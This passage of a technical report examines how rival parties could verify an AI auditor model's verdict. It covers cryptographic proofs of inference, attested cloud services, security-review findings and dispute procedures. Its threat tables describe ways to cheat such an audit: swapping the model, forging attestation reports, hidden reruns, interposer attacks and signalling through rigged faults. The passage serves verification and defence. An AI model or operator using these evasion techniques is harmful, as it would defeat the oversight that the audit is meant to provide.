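The auditor model reads each document separately, so several GPUs could share the work, and ten would finish in about half a day. At the public rental price that Solberg uses, 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, the proofs would cost just over \$300, a tiny sum for a state. For a monthly audit, computing time is no longer the main obstacle.

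The main obstacle is secrecy, which the extrapolation does not account for. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and the relying party needs the full text to check them. FlashProve hides the weights, but Infobae reports that checking a proof requires the question as well as the answer, and in the audit the question contains the inspected party's documents. NanoZK can hide the input, but Wang has tested it only on very small models, and none of the three systems can yet do everything the audit requires.

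The estimate also leaves out three pieces of work:

- **Linking the proof to the committed documents.** The proof has to show that the text the model read matches the document root in the manifest. This should be cheap. Solberg has built a circuit that proves one step of a hash function in 2.8 microseconds, and 80 MB of text needs about 1.25 million steps, or 3.5 seconds. That excludes the cost of committing to the intermediate values, which he has not measured.
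- **Splitting the text into tokens.** Sable starts from tokens and leaves the splitting to a customer who can see the text. A dishonest inspected party could split incriminating words in unusual ways, so that the model misreads them. The audit's proof therefore has to cover the tokenizer.
- **Combining the answers.** Separate proofs would reveal all 10,000 answers. To release only one bit, the inspected party has to keep the answers hidden and prove that the decision rule turns them into the reported verdict.

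One solution to the secrecy problem is recursion, in which the inspected party checks the large proofs itself and then gives the relying party a small zero-knowledge proof that they passed. Solberg plans this for Sable but has built only the first components. FlashProve offers some evidence that secrecy need not make proving much slower, since it hides the weights and still takes about as long per active parameter as Sable's proofs of ordinary models.

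FlashProve's default check also suits an auditor that answers YES or NO, because it covers only the token that follows the text. But its limit of 1,024 tokens includes the prompt, so each document would have to be cut into about three pieces, and the auditor might miss a violation described across a cut. Proving 30,000 pieces would take a little over three days on one H100. The proofs would total 563 GB, and checking them 24 at a time on a 24-thread computer would take about seven hours.

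Sable could already be useful in a guarded room. The inspected party would run the model and produce the proofs outside, then bring the proofs in with the documents. Checking about 4,900 proofs at 19 seconds each takes 26 hours on one processor core, or about an hour on a 32-core server. The room would hold one ordinary computer and about 700 GB of proofs. It would need no GPU, so neither side would have to trust Nvidia's closed software.

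### A trillion-parameter auditor

A larger auditor model would probably be a mixture of experts. Suppose it has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. If proving time depends only on the active parameters, FlashProve's speed implies about 58 tokens per second, and proving the audit would take four days on one H100.

Proving time doesn't fall in proportion to the number of parameters used. Solberg compared two models from the same family, one ordinary and one a mixture of experts that uses about a tenth as many parameters per token. Proving 4,096 tokens took 121.8 seconds for the ordinary model and 84.7 seconds for the other, only 30% less. Attention, normalisation and the choice of experts still require work for every token in every layer, however few experts the model uses. Per active parameter, Solberg's mixture of experts took 6 to 11 times as long to prove as FlashProve's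 much larger one. At that rate, the trillion-parameter audit would take between three and six weeks on one GPU.

The one-time commitment also has to cover every weight, active or not. FlashProve needs 39 minutes and about 290 GB of ordinary memory for 400 billion parameters. If both scale in proportion, a trillion parameters would need about 1.6 hours and roughly 700 GB.

### The proved model is a rounded one

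Proof systems work with whole numbers, so they prove an integer version of the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that this version "is not what runs", so an honest commercial provider may be unable to prove the answer it gave. In FlashProve's own tests, none of 192 stored answers from ordinary software matched the integer model's preferred token at every position, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

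Two rivals can avoid that mismatch by naming the integer model as the auditor model in the manifest. Integer arithmetic would also let American and Chinese chips produce identical results. The rivals would still have to accept the integer model's lower accuracy. Sable's integer version of a 32-billion-parameter model picked the same next token as the 16-bit original 86% of the time, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The loss on two standard benchmarks was smaller, between 1.4 and 1.7 points for the newer models that Solberg tried.

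Average scores can hide changes in borderline answers. Solberg found that rounding shifted the score gap between a model's top two answers to multiple-choice questions by 1.8 to 2.3 points. In document 4,217, YES leads NO by only 0.5 points, so a shift of that size could turn a violation into a clean verdict. The parties therefore have to reset the threshold when they retest the model in integer form.

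*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) studied how different kinds of rounding affect the accuracy of nine language models. Rounding the activations reduced accuracy much more than rounding the weights. In several large models, the biggest loss came from the table used for the inverse square root in the normalisation step, and enlarging only that table restored nearly all of the accuracy. Wang found almost no loss from tables of 65,536 entries, but he tested small models such as GPT-2. The newer results suggest that his finding may not hold for an auditor large enough to be useful.

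Yoon and colleagues also measured how much computing DeepProve needs to prove the generation of a whole answer. Using fewer bits or smaller tables didn't reduce it in proportion. An audit that runs once a month has time for the more precise settings anyway. Solberg estimates that representing the numbers behind attention with 12 bits instead of 8 would recover about a third of Sable's lost accuracy and add 30% to the proving time for short texts. That would add a day or two to the audit on one GPU, although Sable can't yet prove that version.

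### Proofs that check only a sample

Song handles the rounding problem by proving the original floating-point run within a tolerance and checking only randomly chosen parts of it. The default settings accept a run in which just under half of the computation is wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% multiplies the work of proving by 6.6. Song's design does not aim to detect small changes to the output, so a single changed answer could pass.

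*Seal, Then Sample* applied its sampled-layer scheme to a 70-billion-parameter model in a single run. A proof that covers 8 of 80 layers has a 10% chance of catching a host that falsified one layer. The spot openings described in the previous section have the same weakness.

### Errors in the proof software

A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Anthropic used Lean, a tool for writing machine-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. Help Net Security notes that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might differ, and that Anthropic doesn't promise they match. The release includes a slow checker written in Lean, which the soundness theorem covers, and a fast one written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof.

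The relying party depends on the checking program, which it can write itself or have several teams write independently. A bug in the inspected party's proving software can't make a correct checker accept a false verdict, but it could prevent an honest proof or leak information about the documents. The inspected party should build its own proving software, because a version supplied by its rival could hide pieces of the documents in the random numbers that mask the proof. It should also send the proof at a fixed time. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to generate a proof could reveal something about the weights, and the same may be true of documents.

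Small mistakes in the design can break soundness completely. Sable's arithmetic wraps around after about 2.1 billion, so a false table entry used exactly that many times would add up to zero in the sum. A long text needs hundreds of billions of lookups, enough for this to happen, so Solberg splits them into smaller groups. In another test, he removed one range limit from both the proving and checking programs, and a forged proof then passed. Sable's protocol has no machine-checked proof, and neither system has faced years of attempts to break it.

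### False documents and repeated runs

A proof can't expose false documents or rehearsals, so the parties still need numbered jobs, the late seed, and commitments made when the records are created.

Without an enclave, the relying party loses one safeguard of the numbered-job procedure, because it can no longer encrypt its random number so that only the audit program can read it. The inspected party will learn the seed and know the verdict before it sends anything. It can't get a different verdict by repeating the run, since the integer model always gives the same answer for the same seed, but it can refuse to produce a proof. It might even have an excuse, because Sable's integer model is undefined on inputs that push a value out of range, and an honest prover has to stop when that happens. None of 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or 160 artificial texts designed to cause trouble pushed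 a value out of range, but Solberg notes that someone who knows the weights could search for an input that does. The rule that a missing verdict counts as a failed inspection should therefore also cover a missing proof, whatever the reason given.

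## What attested services already in use show

Proofs of inference for large models are only months old, but companies have run AI models for the public on attested hardware since 2024. Users send private messages or documents to a server. The operator promises that nobody, including its own staff, can read them, and offers attestation as evidence.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Meta Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute | Cohere Model Vault Encrypted |
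|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Requests too complex for the user's device | AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries | Gemini models for phone features | Language models for businesses |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device | The WhatsApp app | In 2025, Google's internal systems; device checks announced in 2026 | Software on the customer's side, helped by Nvidia or Intel |
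| What the operator publishes | Every production image; source code for a few components | Records of images and hashes of prompts | Hashes of server programs | Approved measurements, and code that Cohere calls open and reproducible |
| Transparency log | Apple's own | Run by Cloudflare | Google's own | Public Sigstore log |
| Outside review | Early access for auditors; rewards for researchers | Two reviews, 49 findings | One review in 2025, 11 findings | None cited in its attestation guide |

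Attested hardware can serve large numbers of people. According to Google, Private AI Compute runs on the infrastructure that serves its most advanced models at millions of queries per second.

The messaging service Signal uses enclaves for a narrower job. Its app finds which people in a user's address book also use Signal, and an Intel SGX enclave does the matching so that Signal can't see the contacts. Signal publishes the enclave's source code, and the app contains the measurement it expects. The lookup program is far smaller than a language-model server, so outsiders can realistically read all of it. An otherwise critical article about enclaves on the security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) calls this exactly the kind of system they make possible, though it relies on SGX, which WireTap broke.

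### Who does the checking

An Apple device sends data to Private Cloud Compute only if the server attests to running software listed in a public log, according to an Apple statement that Willison (2024) quotes. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac start a published image, modify it, and check the log for consistency. However, Apple has released source code for only some components, including those The Hacker News (2024) lists. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, neither Apple nor Meta has fully reproducible builds. Researchers can therefore study the image that runs, but mostly as machine code.

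When Private AI Compute started, Google's phones relied on two Google systems to check a server instead of checking the chip maker's signature themselves. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the service for the security company NCC Group in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. The phone encrypted its request with a public key built into its software. Google's key store held the private key and used it only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network. Borg Prime issued the token after checking the server's attestation report.

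Anderson and colleagues explain that Google, acting as an organisation, could make Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server, which could then copy users' data elsewhere. They think Google inevitably has this power because it also designs the chips that run the model. In 2025, only auditors whom Google admitted to its internal systems could check whether a component had been compromised. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has since published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to check the software before sending personal data.

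Cohere's customers run the checking software themselves. On AMD servers, it checks the processor's report directly and uses an Nvidia service to check the GPU. On Intel servers, it accepts a token signed by an Intel service. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* says the firmware, kernel, inference workload, container policy and GPU software are measured, but does not mention the model's weights separately. A customer who mainly wants secrecy may not mind, but the relying party in an audit needs to know which weights ran.

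In all four services, the operator also writes the software that checks the operator. Apple makes both the iPhone and the server, and WhatsApp's app contains the minimum firmware levels that Meta's servers must meet. Two rivals can't accept this, so each has to write its own program to run the thirteen checks.

### What the security reviews found

Meta commissioned two reviews of Private Processing. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on one, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. The other, by the security company Trail of Bits, took 12 weeks and produced 28 findings, eight of them of high severity, as Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) records. Four findings described in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) are especially relevant to an audit:

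| Flaw | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix | Consequence for the audit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server loaded settings after the measurement | Made the enclave load malicious code | Accept only safe characters and reject dangerous settings | The job manifest also arrives after the measurement, so the program should accept only the fields it expects |
| The measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware | Invented a device that could read and write protected memory | A bootloader that checks the tables | The agreed image must do the same, because the host supplies the tables |
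| The app believed the firmware level in AMD's report | Run old, vulnerable firmware that claimed to be new | Read the level from AMD's certificate | Check 4 has to use the certificate on AMD machines |
| The report contained no fresh random value | Stolen one report with its keys and reused them indefinitely | Put a random value from each connection in the report | Check 9 prevents this |

The app would have accepted the attestation in all four cases. None of the flaws was in the chip, and a well-funded engineering team had missed them all before the review. Two rivals writing an audit program should expect similar mistakes.

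Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues fully and four partly. It gave reasons for leaving the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unfixed. It also began publishing the identities of authorised host machines in external logs. Trail of Bits had rated the lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem, and in April 2026 it still called full reproducibility challenging. A flaw discovered later, which lets an attacker divert a connection to another machine, also affects Private Processing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

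NCC Group's review of Google's service took 100 person-days and produced 11 findings, none above medium risk. The scope excluded the phone apps and the underlying AMD platform, so the result can't be compared directly with Meta's. The reviewers also lacked permission to inspect some systems. Google crashed three programs while the reviewers watched on a shared screen, to show that a crash would not save users' data in a memory dump. A rival would need access to the machine to run that test.

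The reviewers also found problems in the tools that auditors use to check Google's published records. One program printed its input unaltered, so an attacker who controlled the input could make it display a false confirmation. It also reported no error afterwards, which would mislead any script that used it. Google says it has fixed this. The instructions didn't explain how to validate the signing keys, so an auditor who followed them would have accepted records signed with any key. The relying party's checking software therefore needs as careful a review as the audit program.

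The three reviews produced 60 findings and took about 275 person-days, if Trail of Bits' 12 weeks were one person's work. An audit program without user accounts, image processing or a chat interface would have fewer places for mistakes, but each rival would have to pay for its own review and repeat part of it after every change.

### One company's software in another's building

Apple announced in June 2026 that it would run some Private Cloud Compute work in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX and Nvidia GPUs. For that work, the company that chooses the software no longer owns the building. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several measures that go beyond ordinary attestation.

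Apple treats everything from the firmware and the host's operating system upwards as part of the trusted computing base, rather than relying on the enclave alone to keep out someone who controls the host. It also promises to publish all the binaries. Two rivals could demand the same in a jointly guarded room, as a precaution against attacks like Fabricked.

An append-only ledger lists every Google machine in the service. It has the same benefits and limits as the registries of chips at known sites. For components that could leak users' data, the evidence about the software must also come from at least two hardware makers that are independent of each other.

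The design includes Google's own security chip, Titan, which adds little protection against Google itself if it provides one of the two signatures. Rivals could adapt the design by putting a small security chip from each side in the server and requiring both to sign the start-up measurements. A chip that only measures and signs is much easier to make than a GPU, so a Chinese party could supply one for an American server. The two chips would not protect against a processor fault after start-up.

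Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. Google, a business partner that provided technology for Apple's models, has little reason to attack the service. Apple's measures show what a cautious customer can negotiate with a host, but they have not been tested against a host that wanted a particular answer.

### Tests between organisations with secrets from each other

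The closest real cases to the audit are evaluations in which the developer won't share its model's weights and the evaluator won't share its questions. A government institute, for example, might hold classified weapons questions that would lose their value if the developer could train on them. The Cambridge protocol for running benchmarks in enclaves addresses this problem.

OpenMined's demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which Harack cites, was one step towards this. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). Google also sells Confidential Space, a platform for joint computations. NCC Group (2025) found mostly low-severity weaknesses in how Google had configured it. An Intel service checks the attestation and Amazon can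 store the data, so customers don't have to trust Google alone. That may be enough for an American and a European company, but a Chinese state body would still depend on three American companies.

These tests show that two organisations can agree on code and on what it may release. They are weaker evidence that attestation prevents cheating. A developer gains from a good score, but cheating would risk its reputation for one evaluation, and none of the tests had a state laboratory try to break the hardware.

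*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, quotes Anthropic's public commitment to a prototype that would "sign" a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a prototype of this kind. It proves only an integer version of a model, so it can't yet sign the answers that Anthropic's paying customers receive.

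The workshop took place on 17 May 2026 and brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems. Its summary gives a useful picture of how ready the methods were:

- **Showing which model version is running** appeared feasible with current methods. Developers have their own reason to want it, because it would reveal tampering by insiders.
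- **Confidential computing** was available but offered limited protection against physical attacks. It was typically unsuitable for models whose weights take up several terabytes. The 64 GB model in the worked example is far below that size.
- **Cryptographic proofs** had been many orders of magnitude slower than the model itself. Participants thought real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years, and FlashProve and Sable have since narrowed the gap.
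- **Recomputation** had a prototype that copes with runs whose results differ slightly.
- **Sensors** that record power use gave only a coarse picture, though they reveal fewer secrets.

According to the summary, attestation from inside a data centre controlled by a hostile state is probably insufficient on its own and should be combined with outside measurements. The summary also lists using AI models to analyse confidential data and share only aggregate results as a topic for future research. An auditor model does this, so in May the field regarded both the auditing and the evidence for it as unfinished.

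### Which practices carry over to rivals

Some of these services' practices would suit an audit with little change. Meta has an outside company keep the log of its images and prompts, and rivals could likewise appoint a neutral log keeper. Apple rules out any interface through which its staff could get around the protections, even during an outage. A small company called sol pbc has removed every form of remote login from its server image (jer and extro, 2026, *confidential processing*). An audit program should also write no error messages that the host can read, because they could reveal parts of the documents. Anderson and colleagues found that developers could see a crashed program's error output. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, in which engineers feed the system malformed or hostile input. Each rival could write such tests for the other to watch.

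The services mainly protect secrecy, but the relying party needs a correct verdict. A WhatsApp user loses little if the server summarises the same messages twice, so the operator has no reason to count runs. An inspected party that can rerun the auditor may be able to choose its verdict. Rivals therefore have to add the numbered jobs and the late seed themselves.

These services also protect users by hiding them among many others, which an audit can't copy directly. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that an attacker be unable to single out one user's data, and Google sends requests through outside relays to hide who sent them. With millions of users, an attacker doesn't know which machine to tamper with in advance. In the audit, the host knows whose documents the machine will read and when. Choosing the machine at random just before the run, from a large fleet that neither side owns,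 would restore some of the uncertainty. If an attacker had tampered with 10 of 1,000 machines, the draw would pick one of them 1% of the time.

The operators also rely on publicity. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets the goal that any attempt to weaken the protections must either stop the system or become publicly discoverable. Few users will look, but a few researchers might, and Meta would lose customers in a scandal. A state hiding a treaty violation may accept a scandal years later in exchange for a clean verdict now. But each rival has more reason to inspect the log than any WhatsApp user, and can employ people to do it full time. Public rewards for finding flaws would also help, since the audit image contains no secrets.

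Finally, the services change their software often, and old versions can remain in use. When sol pbc replaced an image in November 2026, the old one, which had two known security flaws, kept serving customers whose apps had not yet updated. Rivals can avoid this because they sign a new manifest for each monthly job, and either side can refuse an image with a published flaw. A guilty party could stall by refusing images, so the agreement should set a deadline for producing a repaired image and name an older one to use if the deadline passes.

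## Combining the checks into one procedure

No single method described so far covers every way of cheating, so the parties have to combine several. The table assumes both sides have signed a job manifest containing hashes of the model, the settings and the documents. "Partly" means the method makes the cheat harder but doesn't rule it out.

| Threat | Attestation report | Joint custody | Recomputation on an independent machine | Proof of inference | Numbered job with a late seed | Records committed when created |
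|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed model | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Changed settings | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| False inputs: documents swapped after the commitment | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| False inputs: documents false or missing from the start | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Forged report | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Opened machine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
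| Hidden rerun | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Compelled chip maker | No | No | Yes, with chips from another country | Yes | No | No |

Proofs of inference work well here, but they don't yet hide the documents, so the relying party would have to check them in a guarded room.

A cheat will look for the row with the weakest defence, so the whole procedure is about as strong as that row. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, makes the same point about treaty inspections. Adding a third way to detect a changed model would not reveal a memo that the inspected party never filed. To catch such omissions, the paper suggests that employees could see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, meet inspectors regularly in person, and receive rewards for reporting a false declaration.

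### Checks that fail together

Two checks on the same row add less assurance than they appear to if they share a component. Suppose each check misses a forgery 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it 0.25% of the time. But if a shared component causes four of those five percentage points, both miss it about 4% of the time.

An attested run on one Nvidia server and a recomputation on another both depend on Nvidia's firmware and CUDA software. If CUDA contained a hidden function that lowered the score of any document containing a certain phrase, both machines would lower the score and the hashes of the scores would match. Using one Intel and one AMD processor avoids relying on a single maker, but the two share a design weakness. Neither company's server memory has freshness, meaning that it can't detect when someone with physical access has replaced current data with an older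 encrypted copy.

If all parties run the same audit program, a bug in its document reader affects every machine. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore calls for at least three computing systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, with separately sourced parts and as little common code as possible. All three would still run the same weights, so a backdoor in the auditor model would affect all of them.

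Using independent machines makes bit-exact comparison harder, because similar machines produce identical results more easily. The draft proposes that an ordinary processor imitate the order in which the original GPU added its numbers. The developer of a program that does this has demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion parameters, but the program is slow and unoptimised. Using the integer version of the auditor model avoids the conflict between independence and bit-exact comparison.

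The draft also suggests how a party could use a fast chip it doesn't trust. A small trusted computer gives the chip the inputs but not the result the host claimed, so the chip can't copy it. The computer then compares the chip's result with the host's. This protection is weaker in an audit, because a saboteur can guess that the host wants a low score on an incriminating document. If the host's chip and the checking chip contain the same hidden function, they can produce the same false score without communicating.

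### The worked example in three settings

In one example, a company (the inspected company) has promised another (the relying company) to stay out of a line of research. They rent a protected virtual machine with one GPU from a provider that neither owns and both trust. Each rebuilds the software image, and both sign the manifest. The inspected company then publishes the document root and its commitment to a random number. Both companies check the launch report, including that the chip belongs to the provider. The relying company sends its own random number to the virtual machine and receives the verdict and final report about an hour later. If someone disputes the result, the companies rerun the job at a second provider that has the same type of GPU.

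Both companies have to trust the chip makers and trust the provider not to let anyone attach an interposer. Trusting the provider is reasonable as long as it gains nothing from the verdict, but a bribed technician could still defeat the audit.

When a regulator audits a developer that won't let its documents leave the building, the developer runs the audit each month on its own server and sends the regulator the attestation report. The report is weak evidence by itself, because the developer can open the server. But a regulator usually has legal power to enter the building. After each verdict, the regulator draws a random number, and in one month out of four on average, its inspectors bring their own server and recompute all 10,000 scores on site.

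A developer that forged every verdict would have a 3% chance of avoiding such a visit for a year ($0.75^{12}$). A developer that forged only one verdict would have a 75% chance of avoiding one that month, so a regulator worried about a single memo should visit every month. The inspectors leave their server's disks behind, and the developer has to trust that no other part of the server has kept a copy of the documents. The regulator has to trust that the archive is complete, and whistleblowers help most with that, since staff know which systems feed the auditor.

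**Two rival states.** Here the audit runs in a room that both sides guard, in the inspected party's building or a neutral one.

1. Both sides and a neutral state sign a manifest naming an integer version of the auditor model. Each writes its own program from the same specification.
2. Each brings a machine from its own supply chain. No network cable enters the room, and shielding blocks radio signals.
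3. The inspected party commits to its documents and its random number, then loads the documents. Only then does the relying party enter its own random number, which completes the seed.
4. Each machine checks the documents against their root and computes all 10,000 scores.
5. If the three hashes of the scores agree, the verdict leaves the room through a glass splitter that gives both sides the same signal. Otherwise nothing leaves.

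Attestation reports can add evidence, but neither side has to rely on them. Both sides still trust the auditor model. The relying party also trusts its own machine, its own guards and the completeness of the archive, while the inspected party trusts that its rival's machine, which has processed every document, can't signal to the outside.

The costs below are rough estimates based on Baker and colleagues' prices of \$2 to rent a GPU for an hour and \$30,000 to buy one. The review time for an audit program is assumed to be half the average for Meta's and Google's services.

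| Setting | Who holds the machine | Machines | Each month | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | Cloud provider | One rented GPU server | About an hour and a few dollars | About 45 person-days of security review per company, plus the build |
| Developer and regulator | Developer; regulator brings its own for visits | Two GPU servers, perhaps \$60,000 each | About an hour, plus a day for two inspectors when they visit | The same, plus legal powers of entry |
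| Two rival states | Both jointly | Three systems, each with one GPU or about ten ordinary servers, plus spares | One to four hours of computing; about ten guards to keep one from each side present at all times | Months for the room, and longer for hostile testing |

### What the published designs call ready

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to detect violations by itself, so several together provide redundancy. They designed the layers for activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, and not all of them suit an audit that takes one GPU an hour. Sensors could miss such a small job, and falsifying it takes so few people that whistleblowers are unreliable. They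 propose checking declarations on a small cluster that both sides secure, an arrangement closer to the guarded room.

An earlier survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, stresses that physical access can often substitute for missing technology (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). A fellow at the institute argued for enclaves in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay that doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views.

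| Source | Ready or nearly ready | Needs research or further work | Time and cost estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Physical inspections; simple enclave tests of AI models "likely" soon | Most other mechanisms, including computing centres that both sides trust | Inspections at once; one type of guarantee processor in under two years; years for most others |
| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need little preparation | Chip features, taps and sensors, which a state could probably get around for now | No dates for the technical layers |
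| Gloria Z, June 2026 | Protected virtual machines, already in commercial use | Open chip designs and reproducible builds need effort; vendor keys and hidden computing have no settled solution | None |
| *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, 2026 | Most parts exist as commercial products | Combining and attacking them; rules for investigating a mismatch | Aims at installation in weeks or months, for under 10% and ideally 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware |

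The survey's estimate for simple enclave tests has held up, as researchers have built several prototypes since 2024. Its two-year estimate for the guarantee processor assumed someone would fund the work. According to Baker and colleagues, grants for it totaled \$4.1 million in 2024, and the published proposals are still designs. The targets in the low-trust draft are its developer's requirements, and nobody has built the system to test them.

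### Whether enclaves belong between states

Gloria Z argues that governments can build on companies' demand for private AI services, which already pays for much of the engineering an inspector would need. An enclave can also enforce a rule, such as a safety filter on every request, without showing anyone the requests. She regards the many published attacks as a sign of complex technology that can improve through testing. She cites open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan, as evidence that chips can become open to inspection. Some of these designs are already in commercial products.

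She concedes that a state could fairly easily extract keys by tapping the memory connection, and that a treaty probably can't rely only on chip makers based in one country. Attestation also covers only what happens inside an enclave, not what else the computer is doing. She estimates that if 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre escaped monitoring, those GPUs could exceed one proposed treaty's limit on AI training in about 100 days.

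*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* rejects enclaves as a foundation for treaties and instead proposes a design in which each side trusts only its own machine. It recommends that researchers give very low priority to general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states could both trust. It cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which left the circuit layout unchanged and was nearly undetectable even with an electron microscope. The draft also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and haven't got beyond the very simplest chips.

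Baker and colleagues keep features inside the chip as one of their six layers because these give the clearest view of what the chip computes. But they cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. They also warn that design flaws could be impossible to repair in chips already sold, and replacing 4 million H100 GPUs would cost about \$120 billion.

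The evidence since then supports each side on a different point. Chip makers have patched most software-only attacks, as Gloria Z would expect, but have declined to fix those that use an interposer. An audit avoids the cost of replacing millions of machines because it needs only a few.

### When the checks disagree

Suppose that the relying party's machine flags document 4,217 and the other two find nothing. A majority vote can't settle the matter, because the relying party has no reason to believe two machines it doesn't trust over its own. The parties should instead follow steps that they agreed on in advance:

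1. **Stop.** Nothing leaves the room except notice of a fault, and the job stays open in the log. The machines stay switched on, because their memory may show the cause.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Both sides sign a list of hashes covering each machine's scores, the software, the documents, the camera recordings and any attestation reports, with that day's revocation lists. The disks and documents stay in the room under a lock from each side.
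3. **Recompute jointly.** With both teams present, a spare machine repeats the job with the same documents and seed. If the disagreement came from a passing memory error, repeating the job on the original machines will remove it. Otherwise, the halving search described earlier finds the first operation on which the machines differ, and a simple computer that both sides accept works out which result is right.

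In the other two settings, an attestation report may fail a check even though the recomputed scores match. The recomputation can still support the verdict, provided the second machine was independent, but the first machine needs to be examined before anyone uses it again.

The search identifies the faulty machine but doesn't show whether the fault was an accident or sabotage. The draft warns that a cheat can pass off violations as malfunctions if the parties excuse every mismatch, but that the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every bug as deliberate. One reader objected in the comments that a cheat could let accidental false alarms pile up until its rival learned to ignore them.

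More machines also produce more false alarms. If each of three machines has a 1% chance of a fault during a monthly audit, honest parties will see at least one disagreement in 30% of years. They will see three or more in about one year in 200, so a third disagreement within a year could trigger a formal investigation. The inspected party needs such a limit too, because its rival could rig a machine to fail in order to signal one bit about the documents.

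Baker and colleagues list responses in order of increasing severity. The first is a request for clarification, ideally through a permanent joint commission of experts. The next is a focused investigation of the suspect site or staff, then more intrusive checks, then a pause in the suspect activity. In the worked example, a more intrusive check could mean letting one inspector from a neutral state read document 4,217 in the room. They also suggest partial penalties for unresolved cases, so that a party can't hide a large violation behind a series of ambiguous ones.
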